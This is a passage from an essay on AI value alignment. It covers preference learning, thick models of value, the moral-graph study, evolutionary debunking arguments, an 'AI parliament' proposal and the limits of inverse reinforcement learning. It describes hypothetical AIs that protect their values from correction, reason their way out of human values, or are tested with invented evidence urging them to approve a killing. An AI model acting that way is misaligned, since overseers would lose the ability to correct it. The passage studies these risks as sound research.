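They still consider learning from preferences reasonable for some narrow tasks, including buying groceries, because shoppers usually know how to weigh quality against cost. The man with the biscuits is a harder case because his conflict is about how he wants to live over the coming years, and his assistant will shop for him throughout.

For assistants with such a broad role, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without trying to optimise their life. It may put the person's values ahead of an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so if an angry user wants someone harmed, it might try to dissuade the user and refuse to do the harm.

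Such an assistant could remind the man of his resolution and then buy the biscuits if he still asked for them. It could help the parents write a strong school application without helping them lie about their address. It would also leave nationality out of the landlord's shortlist, regardless of his past choices or considered opinion, because treating applicants decently is part of the job.

Developers already do something like this. In RLHF, evaluators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would enjoy receiving it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are wrong to say the method aligns AI with human preferences. The system learns to approximate a standard, using the evaluators' preferences as data.

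Some of the people who negotiate a system's standards can have more say than others. Most readers might enjoy an AI that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could have a veto. The people most exposed to a harm could have more influence over how an AI avoids it, which would protect the landlord's applicants more than adding up preferences does.

People may find it hard to agree on shared norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that when an AI affects few people besides its user, little is lost if each person has a system that follows their own standards. For other cases, they suggest that designers could use the norms people would agree to if they negotiated. They also expect people to agree on rules more easily than on a single scale for ranking every possible outcome.

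### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to institutions. For example, a social network user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system measures this as engagement, the company as daily active users and the market as quarterly revenue. An AI that did exactly what the company intended would still serve something the user never asked for.

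They trace part of the problem to how people record values. A list of preferences mixes values with fads, social pressure and addiction, and includes no reasons for any of them. Plain text is open to conflicting interpretations. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI instructed to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

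Their alternative is *thick models of value*, which limit what can count as a value or norm and how values fit together, without specifying which values people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which lets people form sentences without determining what they say. A model might count something as a value only if people regard it as part of living well, which would exclude becoming rich as a means to something else. It might require that a real community practises a norm, or that the norm helps people live together. It might also require a new value to improve on older ones. For example, respect for the person you are talking to can improve on honesty and tact by explaining when honesty should come first.

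Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few existing implementations. The one they describe most fully comes from Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that aren't merely means to an end. If you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, looking for a place that allows for intimacy expresses a value. You also need the restaurant to be open, but that isn't something you cherish.

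They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If they replied with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it could ask about choices they had made or someone they admired. It turned each participant's answers into a card listing what a person with that value pays attention to, such as chances for the girl to talk to people with more life experience. The researchers report that 97% of participants ended up with a card.

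Next, GPT-4 wrote stories in which a character moved from one participant's value to another's, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. This *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that gives an item a high score when other high-scoring items point to it. If some people think value A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, both judgments raise D's score.

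Participants typically took 15 minutes, and 89.1% felt afterwards that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed people where their own value ranked, between one that others thought wiser and one they thought less wise, and 89% called its position fair.

The ranking also seems to have reflected relevant experience. The researchers found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. "Informed autonomy" was the most common value in these conversations, appearing in 22% of them. As more judgments came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a direct count of votes. The algorithm had not been given any information about whose experience was relevant, though this is only one value on one question.

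Other results are harder to interpret. Participants endorsed values written for a different question about as often as those written for their own (38.3% against 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, but the cards may have been agreeable enough to suit almost any question. GPT-4 also wrote its stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Running the same stories in reverse would show how much of the agreement came from the storytelling. The team had not yet trained a model on this graph, so nobody knew whether participants would like how such a model behaved.

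Such an interview might help the man with the biscuits. He might say that he looks forward to sitting down with his wife over tea, which neither his purchases nor his resolution would have shown. But the researchers' definition of a value would probably exclude a plain liking for sweet things. Jane is content to want cake because it tastes good, so the definition would probably exclude her preference before anyone voted.

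### Who decides

Someone has to write the list of goods, define what counts as a value or choose who negotiates, and Sugden's worry about people who correct others applies to whoever does. One answer is that designers of systems that learn from preferences make such decisions too, but less openly. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% didn't define values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for them and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant. They argue that optimising preferences already commits a researcher to a view of values, for example that they are individual, unchanging and measurable on a single scale.

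Their sample probably overstates how dominant preferences are, because they drew it from papers citing four well-known papers on learning from human feedback or preferences. But their argument doesn't depend on the percentages. They also worry that developers increasingly use AI systems in place of human evaluators, which removes one of the ways people can contest the values a model learns. Written norms are easier to contest because people can read them and object.

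In the same review, however, Smart and colleagues classed only 3% of the papers as describing values thickly, and pairs of raters agreed on whether a description was thick or thin 52.8% of the time. If researchers who favour thick descriptions can't reliably recognise one, a developer could easily call its own list of values thick when it isn't.

Negotiation usually gives powerful parties better terms, and it excludes some people entirely. The landlord's applicants, for example, don't live in the neighbourhood yet, so a meeting of residents would leave them out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest that standards should be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. But to work out what reasonable people would accept, a designer has to say what makes them reasonable. That account of reasonableness is another idealization, and it needs as much defence as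 Railton's adviser or Yudkowsky's extrapolated humanity.

### Whether agreement is just another preference

People answer a different question when surveyed about norms than when surveyed about preferences. The evidence looks similar because both surveys consist of people's answers, and people who agree to a norm could simply be expressing a preference for living under it. But a juror can find that the prosecution hasn't proved its case while wishing the defendant were in prison. Similarly, the landlord might accept that a good letting agent ignores nationality and still wish that his own agent didn't. An AI that learned from his judgment would treat the applicants differently from one that learned from his wish.

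It is harder to explain why the agreement should bind him. If it binds him because shared rules get everyone more of what they want, then preferences are still the foundation and norms are an efficient way to satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean toward the view that people owe one another rules they can justify to each other as equals. That doesn't reduce to preference, but it is a moral claim, and a landlord who rejects it won't feel bound by what follows from it.

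### Evolved intuitions at the negotiating table

People who negotiate norms judge proposals with the same evolved feelings of fairness, loyalty and disgust that shape their other choices. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a moral graph can be no wiser than the people who contribute to it, and that it may do badly in situations where no human has yet become wise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most evaluators overlook some form of discrimination, an AI trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. A moral graph built on the landlord's street might rank looking after your own as wiser than treating everyone alike.

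Including the people on the other side in the negotiation helps with this kind of bias. The applicants are as loyal to their own families as the residents are to theirs, so a rule that lets insiders exclude outsiders is unlikely to win everyone's agreement. Negotiation helps less with biases that all the parties share. If people care too little about animals or future generations, that bias will go unchallenged unless someone chooses to speak for them.

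Negotiators also could not set their evolved intuitions aside, because they would have little left to reason with. Even the conviction that the applicants deserve fair treatment may be an evolved intuition.

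## Does an evolutionary origin discredit a preference?

If selection gave people the sense that the landlord's applicants deserve fair treatment, one might conclude that this sense has no authority. One might conclude the same about the landlord's suspicion. Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*, which holds that a judgment loses its support because its cause had no connection with its truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the evolutionary version roughly as follows:

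- Evolution explains why people make a certain value judgment.
- Evolution doesn't track the truth about value.
- Therefore, people aren't justified in making that judgment.

The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates the idea with a pill in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). Suppose you believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that causes this belief. The discovery removes your grounds for the belief until you check a history book, but it doesn't show that the belief is false, and Napoleon did in fact lose. Similarly, an evolutionary explanation of the landlord's view of foreigners could show that he has no good grounds for it, but it could not prove the opposite view.

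Debunking a belief by pointing to its cause also requires that the person doesn't hold it for good reasons. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. If the disease only led Marx to notice something that he then found good reasons to believe, it doesn't count against his theory. Debunking arguments therefore work best on judgments that rest on intuition alone.

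Debunking arguments depend less on evolutionary psychology than one might expect. Kahane points out that if a judgment spread by random genetic drift instead of selection, its connection with the truth would be even weaker. Debunkers therefore don't need a correct account of what selection favoured in the Stone Age, but their argument does require that people inherited a strong disposition toward the judgment. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* raises a different doubt about the causal claim. If there are moral truths, people may hold some moral beliefs because they recognised good reasons for them, as people do in mathematics, and a purely scientific account of those beliefs would leave this out.

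### Tastes and judgments

The pill is a problem for beliefs because they can be true or false, but a liking for sweetness can't be either. If the man with the biscuits learned that a pill had given him his sweet tooth, he might be angry with whoever slipped it to him, but the biscuits would taste just as good.

But people also judge whether their preferences are justified, and an evolutionary explanation can weaken the support for those judgments. Derek Parfit thought it irrational to prefer a bad pain in the past to a milder one in the future, a common preference with an obvious evolutionary explanation. In his view, the explanation matters only because it keeps the preference's popularity from counting as evidence that the preference is justified. Kahane thinks the explanation can also undermine the belief that the preference is justified, especially if that belief rests only on intuition,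 though it doesn't show that the preference is unjustified.

A debunker can find almost nothing to discredit in a sweet tooth. Someone who has one might believe that anything so sweet must be nourishing, but he could correct that belief by reading the label.

Parents who love their daughter may also judge that they owe her more than they owe the child who would otherwise get her school place. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) lists this judgment among those that natural selection explains well. If the debunking argument works, the parents can go on loving their daughter, since love isn't a claim, but they can't justify favouring her by how obvious it feels that they should. They would need another reason, such as that children do better when each has adults devoted to them.

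The landlord's suspicion combines a feeling of unease, a belief that foreigners make bad tenants and a judgment that their interests count for less. He can test the belief against rent records. The unease isn't true or false, but he may take it as a sign of danger, and it is an unreliable sign if it evolved as a defence that gives many false alarms. Evolutionary debunking is strongest against the judgment about their interests. Street suggests that a tendency to treat outsiders worse spread because it directed people's help to relatives and to those likely to return it, and neither advantage depends on whether outsiders matter less.

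### Street's dilemma

A judgment can fail to track the truth about value only if there is such a truth. Kahane therefore argues that debunking arguments presuppose objectivism, the view that some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes toward them. Street calls this view realism and uses evolution to argue against it.

Street begins with how much natural selection has influenced what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think that survival is worth pursuing, that children deserve special care and that favours should be returned. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill other men's children. In her account, people inherit unreflective tendencies shaped by selection, not finished moral judgments. Those tendencies, along with culture and reasoning, then influence people's considered judgments.

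Realists have to explain how selection's influence on people's values relates to the evaluative truths they believe in. Street argues that if there is no relation, selection is like the wind and tides acting on a boat bound for Bermuda, which might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could reply that people can correct their course by reflecting on their values. But Street argues that reflection always tests some value judgments against others, so if selection distorted all of them, the judgments people use as tests are distorted too.

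Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped truths about value, much as it favoured those who noticed predators. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that a simpler one is a better explanation, namely that value judgments spread because they prompted useful responses, as the reflex to pull a hand away from a hot surface does. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children did so and left more descendants. This explanation works whether or not the judgment was true. It can also explain why people favour members of their own group, which is hard to explain by a grasp of the truth if those members don't in fact matter more.

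Street concludes that value depends on people's attitudes, though a person's present preferences can still be mistaken. She counts Railton's account of a person's good as antirealist, because what is good for someone would change if their informed desires changed. Her dilemma therefore need not rule out learning what people would want on reflection. But if value depends on attitudes, a landlord who was still suspicious after full reflection might be making no mistake, like the ideally coherent eccentrics in Street's later work.

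### A third factor

Realists can accept that selection didn't track value and still explain why many value judgments are true. Two things can be correlated without either causing the other. For example, a barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure affects both. Enoch (2010) gives an explanation with this structure in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*. Suppose survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led people to pursue survival and to judge that whatever promotes it is good. Many of these judgments would then be true, even though their truth did nothing to help them spread.

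The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes survival is good, which is the sort of judgment under suspicion. Kahane (2014) reports in *Evolution and Impartiality* that defenders reply that nobody can show that perception or mathematics is reliable without relying on some perceptions or some mathematics. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a proof that assumes nothing. But evolution gives people a reason to trust their eyes, since ancestors who misjudged where a cliff ended were less likely to survive. On Street's account there is no similar reason to trust value judgments, so the comparison with perception is weaker than it first appears.

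In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova raises a problem for debunkers by asking what would count as evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken. A sailor heading for Bermuda can tell that the wind has blown her off course only if she knows roughly where Bermuda is. Similarly, someone who sets aside every value judgment can't tell whether selection pushed people toward the moral truth or away from it.

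Enoch's reply also needs some limit, or people could use it to defend almost anything. A landlord who assumed that his own group's survival mattered most could use the same argument to claim that his suspicion usually leads him to the truth.

### Debunking only some judgments

de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, want to debunk partiality and leave impartial concern standing. They take up a problem from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who found two conflicting principles equally credible. Egoism tells people to pursue their own good, and universal benevolence tells them to count everyone's good equally. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that selection explains why people favour themselves and their families, but not why anyone would accept universal benevolence. In their view, people grasp that principle through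 a general ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful for other things.

If they are right, the parents' judgment about the school place loses its support, but the principle that other children's good matters just as much does not. Crisp (2025) revisits their paper under the same title, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, and notes that they don't rule out a justification for favouring one's own children. They deny only that strong feeling is enough to justify it.

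Crisp objects that selection should favour people who care about themselves and their relatives, so it explains pure egoism no better than it explains pure impartiality. He also suspects that most people would find it self-evident that they owe more to their own children. But he has since become more sympathetic to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's conclusion about self-interest. He imagines visiting one planet whose inhabitants throw away something of value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give up their own good for others and don't care who benefits. The first group now seems to him less rational than the second.

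Kahane objects that the argument can't stop at partiality. Universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but doesn't specify what that good consists of. The belief that pain is bad has one of the simplest evolutionary explanations, since a creature that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. Selection also couldn't have favoured caring for one's family without some idea of what was good for them. So if an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and people who accept universal benevolence are left with no account of the good they should promote.

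Extending a debunked concern to more cases doesn't justify it, either. In Kahane's example, a man spends his days counting the blades of grass in his yard, and someone points out that his yard is nothing special. If counting grass is pointless, he should stop rather than start counting all the grass in the world.

Kahane thinks that a morality free of every evolved influence might recommend something like ascetic contemplation and give pain no weight. Someone could still defend the claim that pain is bad, for instance with a third-factor explanation or by giving up realism, but partialists could defend their view in the same way. Kahane recalls Singer saying that he would lean toward antirealism if he couldn't otherwise resist Street's argument. Kahane replies that antirealism would make strict impartiality much harder to defend.

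This is a strong objection to using evolution to choose between moral theories, but it doesn't rule out a more modest use. Kahane allows that if selection influenced some judgments more than others, and we can roughly tell which, we should reduce our confidence in each judgment in proportion to that influence. The landlord could no longer argue that his view must be right because people everywhere feel the same way. But debunking can't settle the dispute between him and his applicants, because their sense of fairness probably has an evolutionary explanation too. The better argument against him is that losing a home harms a foreigner as much as anyone else.

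### Why preferences are not exempt

Dale and Saad argue that debunking matters even when a designer's target is people's preferences, which don't have to match any independent truth. They say this is true of both their psychological and their procedural targets.

People may want an AI to consider where their values came from, and a system that serves their wishes would then have to do so. The origin of a value can also matter if moral truth is whatever people would accept after informed reflection. Suppose someone believes it is always wrong to waste food. If learning the evolutionary history of this belief would lead people to drop it, that history is evidence against the belief, even though the truth depends on their attitudes.

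Debunking can also affect whose preferences count. Designers who combine many people's preferences might exclude preferences that rest on discredited beliefs about outsiders. Conversely, Dale and Saad imagine that people leave out digital minds' preferences because of a bias that evolved when humans had other kinds of partners to cooperate with, in which case the exclusion would lose its support. And if beliefs about fairness spread because they helped people cooperate, that origin could affect which voting procedure counts as fair.

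Dale and Saad also suggest that evolution might discredit the claim that values depend on attitudes. This is less convincing, because it is hard to see why selection would have favoured any particular view about the nature of value.

### The risk of revising too much

An AI might encounter debunking arguments after training. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the arguments from its training data. The premises are scattered through the data, and a capable system could find them online or work them out itself. It might also notice the gap and infer that someone had hidden the arguments because they would justify changing its values.

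Teaching an AI to accept only the good arguments has risks. The AI might learn to give up prejudice against outsiders because the prejudice has tribal origins, and then give up the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. It might look for arguments against values that are hard to satisfy, so that it could replace them with easier ones. It might also doubt its own values because the people who chose them are products of selection.

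Dale and Saad conclude that an AI is safer revising its values too little than too much. They argue that a wrong response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. They compare humanity to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from many mistakes but must not adopt goals that would destroy the whole future.

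This is persuasive for powerful systems, but revising too little also does harm. An assistant that kept acting on the landlord's prejudice would keep turning applicants away, and correcting it years later wouldn't give them the homes they were denied. The asymmetry also depends on people being able to correct the AI. Dale and Saad acknowledge that this may be difficult, since many values give a system a reason to protect them from change. They want AIs that keep their values by default but let human overseers revise them.

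### A parliament of AIs

To reduce the risk, Dale and Saad propose giving power to a parliament of diverse AIs instead of a single AI. The members could differ in their design, training data or instructions, and the parliament would act only with a high level of agreement. A debunking argument that misled one member might not mislead the others, so the parliament would probably fail to act. Overseers could correct this by replacing members.

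Dale and Saad describe a simple test with three copies of GPT-4. One might answer as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong even when they have good results, and one as a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers would give the copies invented evidence that the belief that premature death is bad has an evolutionary origin unrelated to any moral fact. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without being told that the person was hypothetical. A single vote against would block the killing. Dale and Saad report no results, and passing the test would not prove much, because developers already train such models to refuse to endorse killing.

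The members' diversity matters because it makes them less likely to all make the same mistake. Suppose each of three members would wrongly approve a harmful act one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will approve it one time in a thousand, but if they always make the same errors, the risk stays at one in ten. Copies of one model with different instructions may be closer to the second case.

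Requiring agreement also blocks good actions. If each member independently approves a good action nine times in ten, three members will all approve it 73% of the time, but twenty members only 12%. Dale and Saad recognise this trade-off and suggest testing less demanding voting rules. Letting members debate might make their decisions easier for people to understand, but it could lead to groupthink or collusion.

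The proposal assumes that doing nothing for a while is safer than acting, which is false in combat or on a motorway. Running several models also costs more than running one, though Dale and Saad point out that training a model costs far more than running it. They don't know how well a parliament would cope with other arguments for changing an AI's values.

### An AI told to follow moral truth

The most ambitious debunking argument says that evolution has left all our values deeply mistaken. Dale and Saad argue that a designer who distrusts human preferences can't escape this argument by telling an AI to do whatever the true moral theory requires. The designer wouldn't need to know the theory, since the AI could work it out, but the decision to follow it is itself a value judgment, and the designer who makes it has the same evolved mind as everyone else.

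The goal of such an AI's search depends on whether moral realism is true. If Street is right, no moral truth exists apart from people's attitudes, so the instruction would at most tell the AI to work out what people would value on reflection. The designer would still have to decide whose attitudes counted. If Enoch is right, the AI could make progress by starting from evolved convictions, such as the belief that survival is good. But if realism is true and all our value judgments are unreliable, greater intelligence might not help, because the AI would have only those judgments to reason from.

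An AI that accepted realism and tried to remove every evolved influence could be dangerous. It might reach the morality that Kahane describes, in which suffering doesn't matter, and dismiss people's objections as further evidence of evolved bias. People would have trouble arguing with it because their objections would rest on the conviction that suffering is bad.

One defence is that some moral claims are more certain than any premise of a debunking argument. Kahane's example is that setting fire to cats for fun is wrong. A designer could sensibly build an AI to treat such claims as fixed. But the AI would then rely on some human convictions even where its own reasoning about moral truth led to a different conclusion.

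## Can a learner tell a mistake from a preference?

A system that simply serves people's choices doesn't need to know which ones are mistakes, but nearly every other target requires that knowledge. To work out what the man with the biscuits would want on reflection, a designer has to decide whether his purchases were lapses. A designer who treats preferences as evidence of welfare has to discount the mistaken ones.

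Standard inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that mistakes are random. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a learner can't instead discover which choices are mistakes by observing behaviour alone, however much of it the learner sees.

### Five explanations of one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The *reward*, R, is what the person wants. The *planner*, p, is everything that turns wants into actions, including forgetfulness, bias and weakness of will. Together they produce a *policy*, π, which lists what the person does in every possible situation. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

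Suppose Ruth eats a slice of cake every night and says every morning that she regrets it. All the pairs in the table fit.

| What Ruth wants | How she acts on it | What an AI serving her wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| Health more than cake | She gives in when cake is in front of her, but means what she says in the morning | Keep cake out of the house |
| Cake more than health, and to sound careful about her diet | She pursues what she wants without error | Keep buying cake and ignore the regret |
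| Nothing | Her habits would be the same whatever she wanted | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
| To do exactly what she does: one point for eating the cake, one for regretting it | She always picks the action with the most points | Make sure that she keeps eating cake and keeps regretting it |
| Not to do what she does: minus one point for each | She always picks the action with the fewest points | Stop her from doing either |

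Ruth's friends might argue about whether she is weak-willed or secretly happy with her cake. The other three explanations are absurd, but they predict her behaviour just as well. More observation wouldn't help. If Ruth asked a neighbour to lock the cake away, most people would conclude that she is weak-willed, but a learner could equally conclude that she likes to be seen making an effort. Any reward will fit if the planner ignores it and produces Ruth's behaviour anyway.

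### Why the simplest explanation is not the sensible one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits Ruth's behaviour can be turned into a program for that behaviour by adding a short step that applies the planner to the reward. The pair's program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour alone. The explanation that Ruth wants nothing needs only that shortest program and an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is about as simple as any explanation that fits.

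A sensible explanation also has to specify how far each choice departs from what Ruth wants, and describing human error takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose such details add only 50 bits to the explanation. If each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, as in the usual formal version of Occam's razor, the sensible explanation starts out about a million billion times less probable than the absurd one.

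This part of the argument is not a proof. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the sensible ones are more complex. Somebody might still find a short theory of human error. But another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. Take the weak-willed Ruth and reverse both parts, so that she wants to be ill and is systematically bad at it. Her behaviour is the same, and the program is about the same length. If an action is worth V to a Ruth who wants health, an AI that considered the two explanations equally likely would value it at

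½ × V + ½ × (−V) = 0.

It would have no reason to give her vegetables rather than poison.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures of simplicity that include a program's running time, and found that the absurd pairs still do well. They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply these. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Value learning is therefore still possible under the theorem, but designers have to build in some judgments about value before the learner gets any data.

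### What newer results add

Researchers had long known of a milder ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even an ideal expert's behaviour determines a reward only up to a "potential", which is roughly a bonus that a person gains on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. If Ruth gained five points whenever she walked into the kitchen and lost them whenever she walked out, her best plan would stay the same. Rewards that differ only in this way lead to the same best actions as long as the surroundings don't change, so this ambiguity is much less worrying than not knowing whether she wants cake.

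A learner still has to start with an assumption about how people behave, though recent work has made it clearer what follows from each one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes the set of rewards that fit a person's behaviour under each of three standard models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a way to pick one reward from such a set. If people don't behave as the model assumes, the method still returns a definite reward, which may not be theirs but would look no different from a correct answer.

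These methods can be very useful where people choose fairly well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Few drivers keep taking a route they regret. But several rewards can explain the same behaviour, and Rawat and Rust, who survey both machine learning and economics, still count this among the basic problems of both fields.

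### The same dispute in economics

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Being hungry today is no reason to want a different snack next week, but this doesn't tell us whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

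Many behavioural economists try to remove the mistakes from people's choices and recover the "latent" preferences underneath, which Hausman calls *preference purification*. Latent preferences correspond to Armstrong and Mindermann's reward, and the psychological distortions to their planner. Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding choices that people made when they couldn't properly take in the information or carry out their decisions. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose correcting choices with a formula. For example, a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient might have the patient's answers to an old survey about risky treatments. The doctor could estimate how far those answers distorted the probabilities, and then work out what the patient would have chosen without the distortion. Infante and colleagues object that people in such studies often know the probabilities,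 because the researchers state them, so the formula may correct an error that the patient never made.

This paper gives the fullest defence of Sugden's doubt that people contain an "inner rational agent" with true preferences. In its example, Joe picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes, but also perfect self-control and all the relevant information, including exactly what each food would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it. Even so, there may be no fact that settles how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If good reasoning leaves cake and fruit unranked, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking the one that catches his eye.

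Hausman replied that Joe's regrets can show what matters to him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer, without imagining an agent inside him, that he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden responded in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe is thinking about his waistline when he stands in front of the mirror, but is hungry and looking at cake when he is in the cafeteria. He weighs health against small pleasures in both places and reaches different answers. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted that too. Asking him which setting shows his true self may not help, since his answer could depend on where he is when asked.

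This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a single regret, but some regrets are steadier than others. Ruth's assistant could ask her about the cake at breakfast, after dinner and as she is about to eat it. If she called it a mistake every time, her regret would not just depend on when she was asked. The assistant would still have to assume that her steady judgment counts for more than her equally steady behaviour.

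Hausman has since changed his position. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) accepts that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's case for nudging people toward better choices did rely on an inner rational agent. He contrasts the mistake Gertrude makes in *Hamlet*, when she drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned, with one made by his friend Mary, who is close to diabetic but takes two helpings of chocolate mousse and regrets them the next morning. Gertrude's mistake is easy to identify because correcting her false belief would have changed her choice, whereas Mary knew what was in the mousse.

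Both sides of the dispute agree that some errors are easy to identify. Infante and colleagues accept that people are making a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to overpay for identical electricity. Part of the landlord's behaviour may also be a mistake. He may want tenants who pay and wrongly believe that foreigners don't, or he may simply not want foreigners. His past decisions fit both explanations, but an assistant could show him the rent records and see whether he changes his mind.

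For cases like Mary's, Hausman now relies on rules of thumb instead of her true preferences. He reasons that fruit is healthier than mousse, that health is good, and that mousse has no other generally important advantage. He thinks such rules justify putting the fruit at the front of the counter, though perhaps not forcing anyone to eat it. Jane, who likes her cream cake, would count better taste as an important advantage. Hausman's rules are normative assumptions about welfare, and they already include a view of how much pleasure matters.

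*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by arguing that it needs only "structural" rationality, which philosophers usually take to mean that a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the need for an inner agent, but the workers' choices would fit together whether they always picked the apple or always picked the Mars bar. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, the main approaches infer people's true preferences either by assuming that these don't vary with context or by respecting consumer sovereignty.

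Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. An economist may tidy inconsistent choices to fit a model without claiming to have found what people really want. AI developers could treat a learned reward the same way. It would still be useful for predictions, but it would not justify an assistant in overruling Ruth on the grounds that it knows her true preferences.

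### A steak wanted only when it is in sight

Purification usually treats what happens to be in view as irrelevant to what a person really wants. Samuelson and Swinkels's steak is a hard case for this approach, because their model explains why selection might make an appetite depend on whether the food is in sight. In their numerical example, eating a steak is worth 1/8 to a man and leaving a visible one uneaten is worth −1/4. Suppose he also thinks that eating it would lower his chance of success by 0.2. (This last figure is invented for illustration.) His three possible outcomes are then worth:

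- no steak in sight and none eaten: 0
- eating the steak: 0.125 − 0.2 = −0.075
- seeing the steak and refusing it: −0.25

When deciding whether to go hunting, he stays home, because 0 is better than −0.075. At the table he eats, because −0.075 is better than −0.25. A learner that recorded only "steak" and "no steak" would find him inconsistent, but one that also recorded whether the steak was in view would find that he ranks the three outcomes consistently and makes no mistake.

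A purifier who still wants to call one of the two feelings an error must choose which. If the discomfort of refusing is the error, a good assistant helps the man turn down the steak at the table. If his true pull toward steak is the stronger one he feels at the table, he should have gone on the hunt. If both feelings count, the assistant should keep steaks out of his sight but let him eat one that is already in front of him.

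The evolutionary explanation doesn't favour any of these. Both feelings helped ancestors in the world Samuelson and Swinkels describe, so neither was an error by the standard of ancestral fitness. Today both may lead him to eat more than is good for him, but that makes them errors only by the standard of his health, and someone has to choose that standard.

### What could supply the missing assumptions

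A learner can't rely on people's statements about their own errors without further assumptions. Ruth says that the cake is a mistake, but speech is behaviour too, so the theorem also covers it, and a learner can interpret her regret as a pose. To have her assistant believe her, a designer has to assume that she is sincere and that what she says in the morning should override what she chooses when she eats. Sincerity is usually a safe assumption, but letting her statement override her choice is already a decision about value. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

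Models of bounded planning build particular human limits into the learner. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with limits such as failing to look far ahead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study one well-documented pattern, in which people give a reward that is t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). In their example k is 1, and joining a gym costs 1 now, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefit of 30 comes a step after that. At the start, the whole plan is worth

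−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

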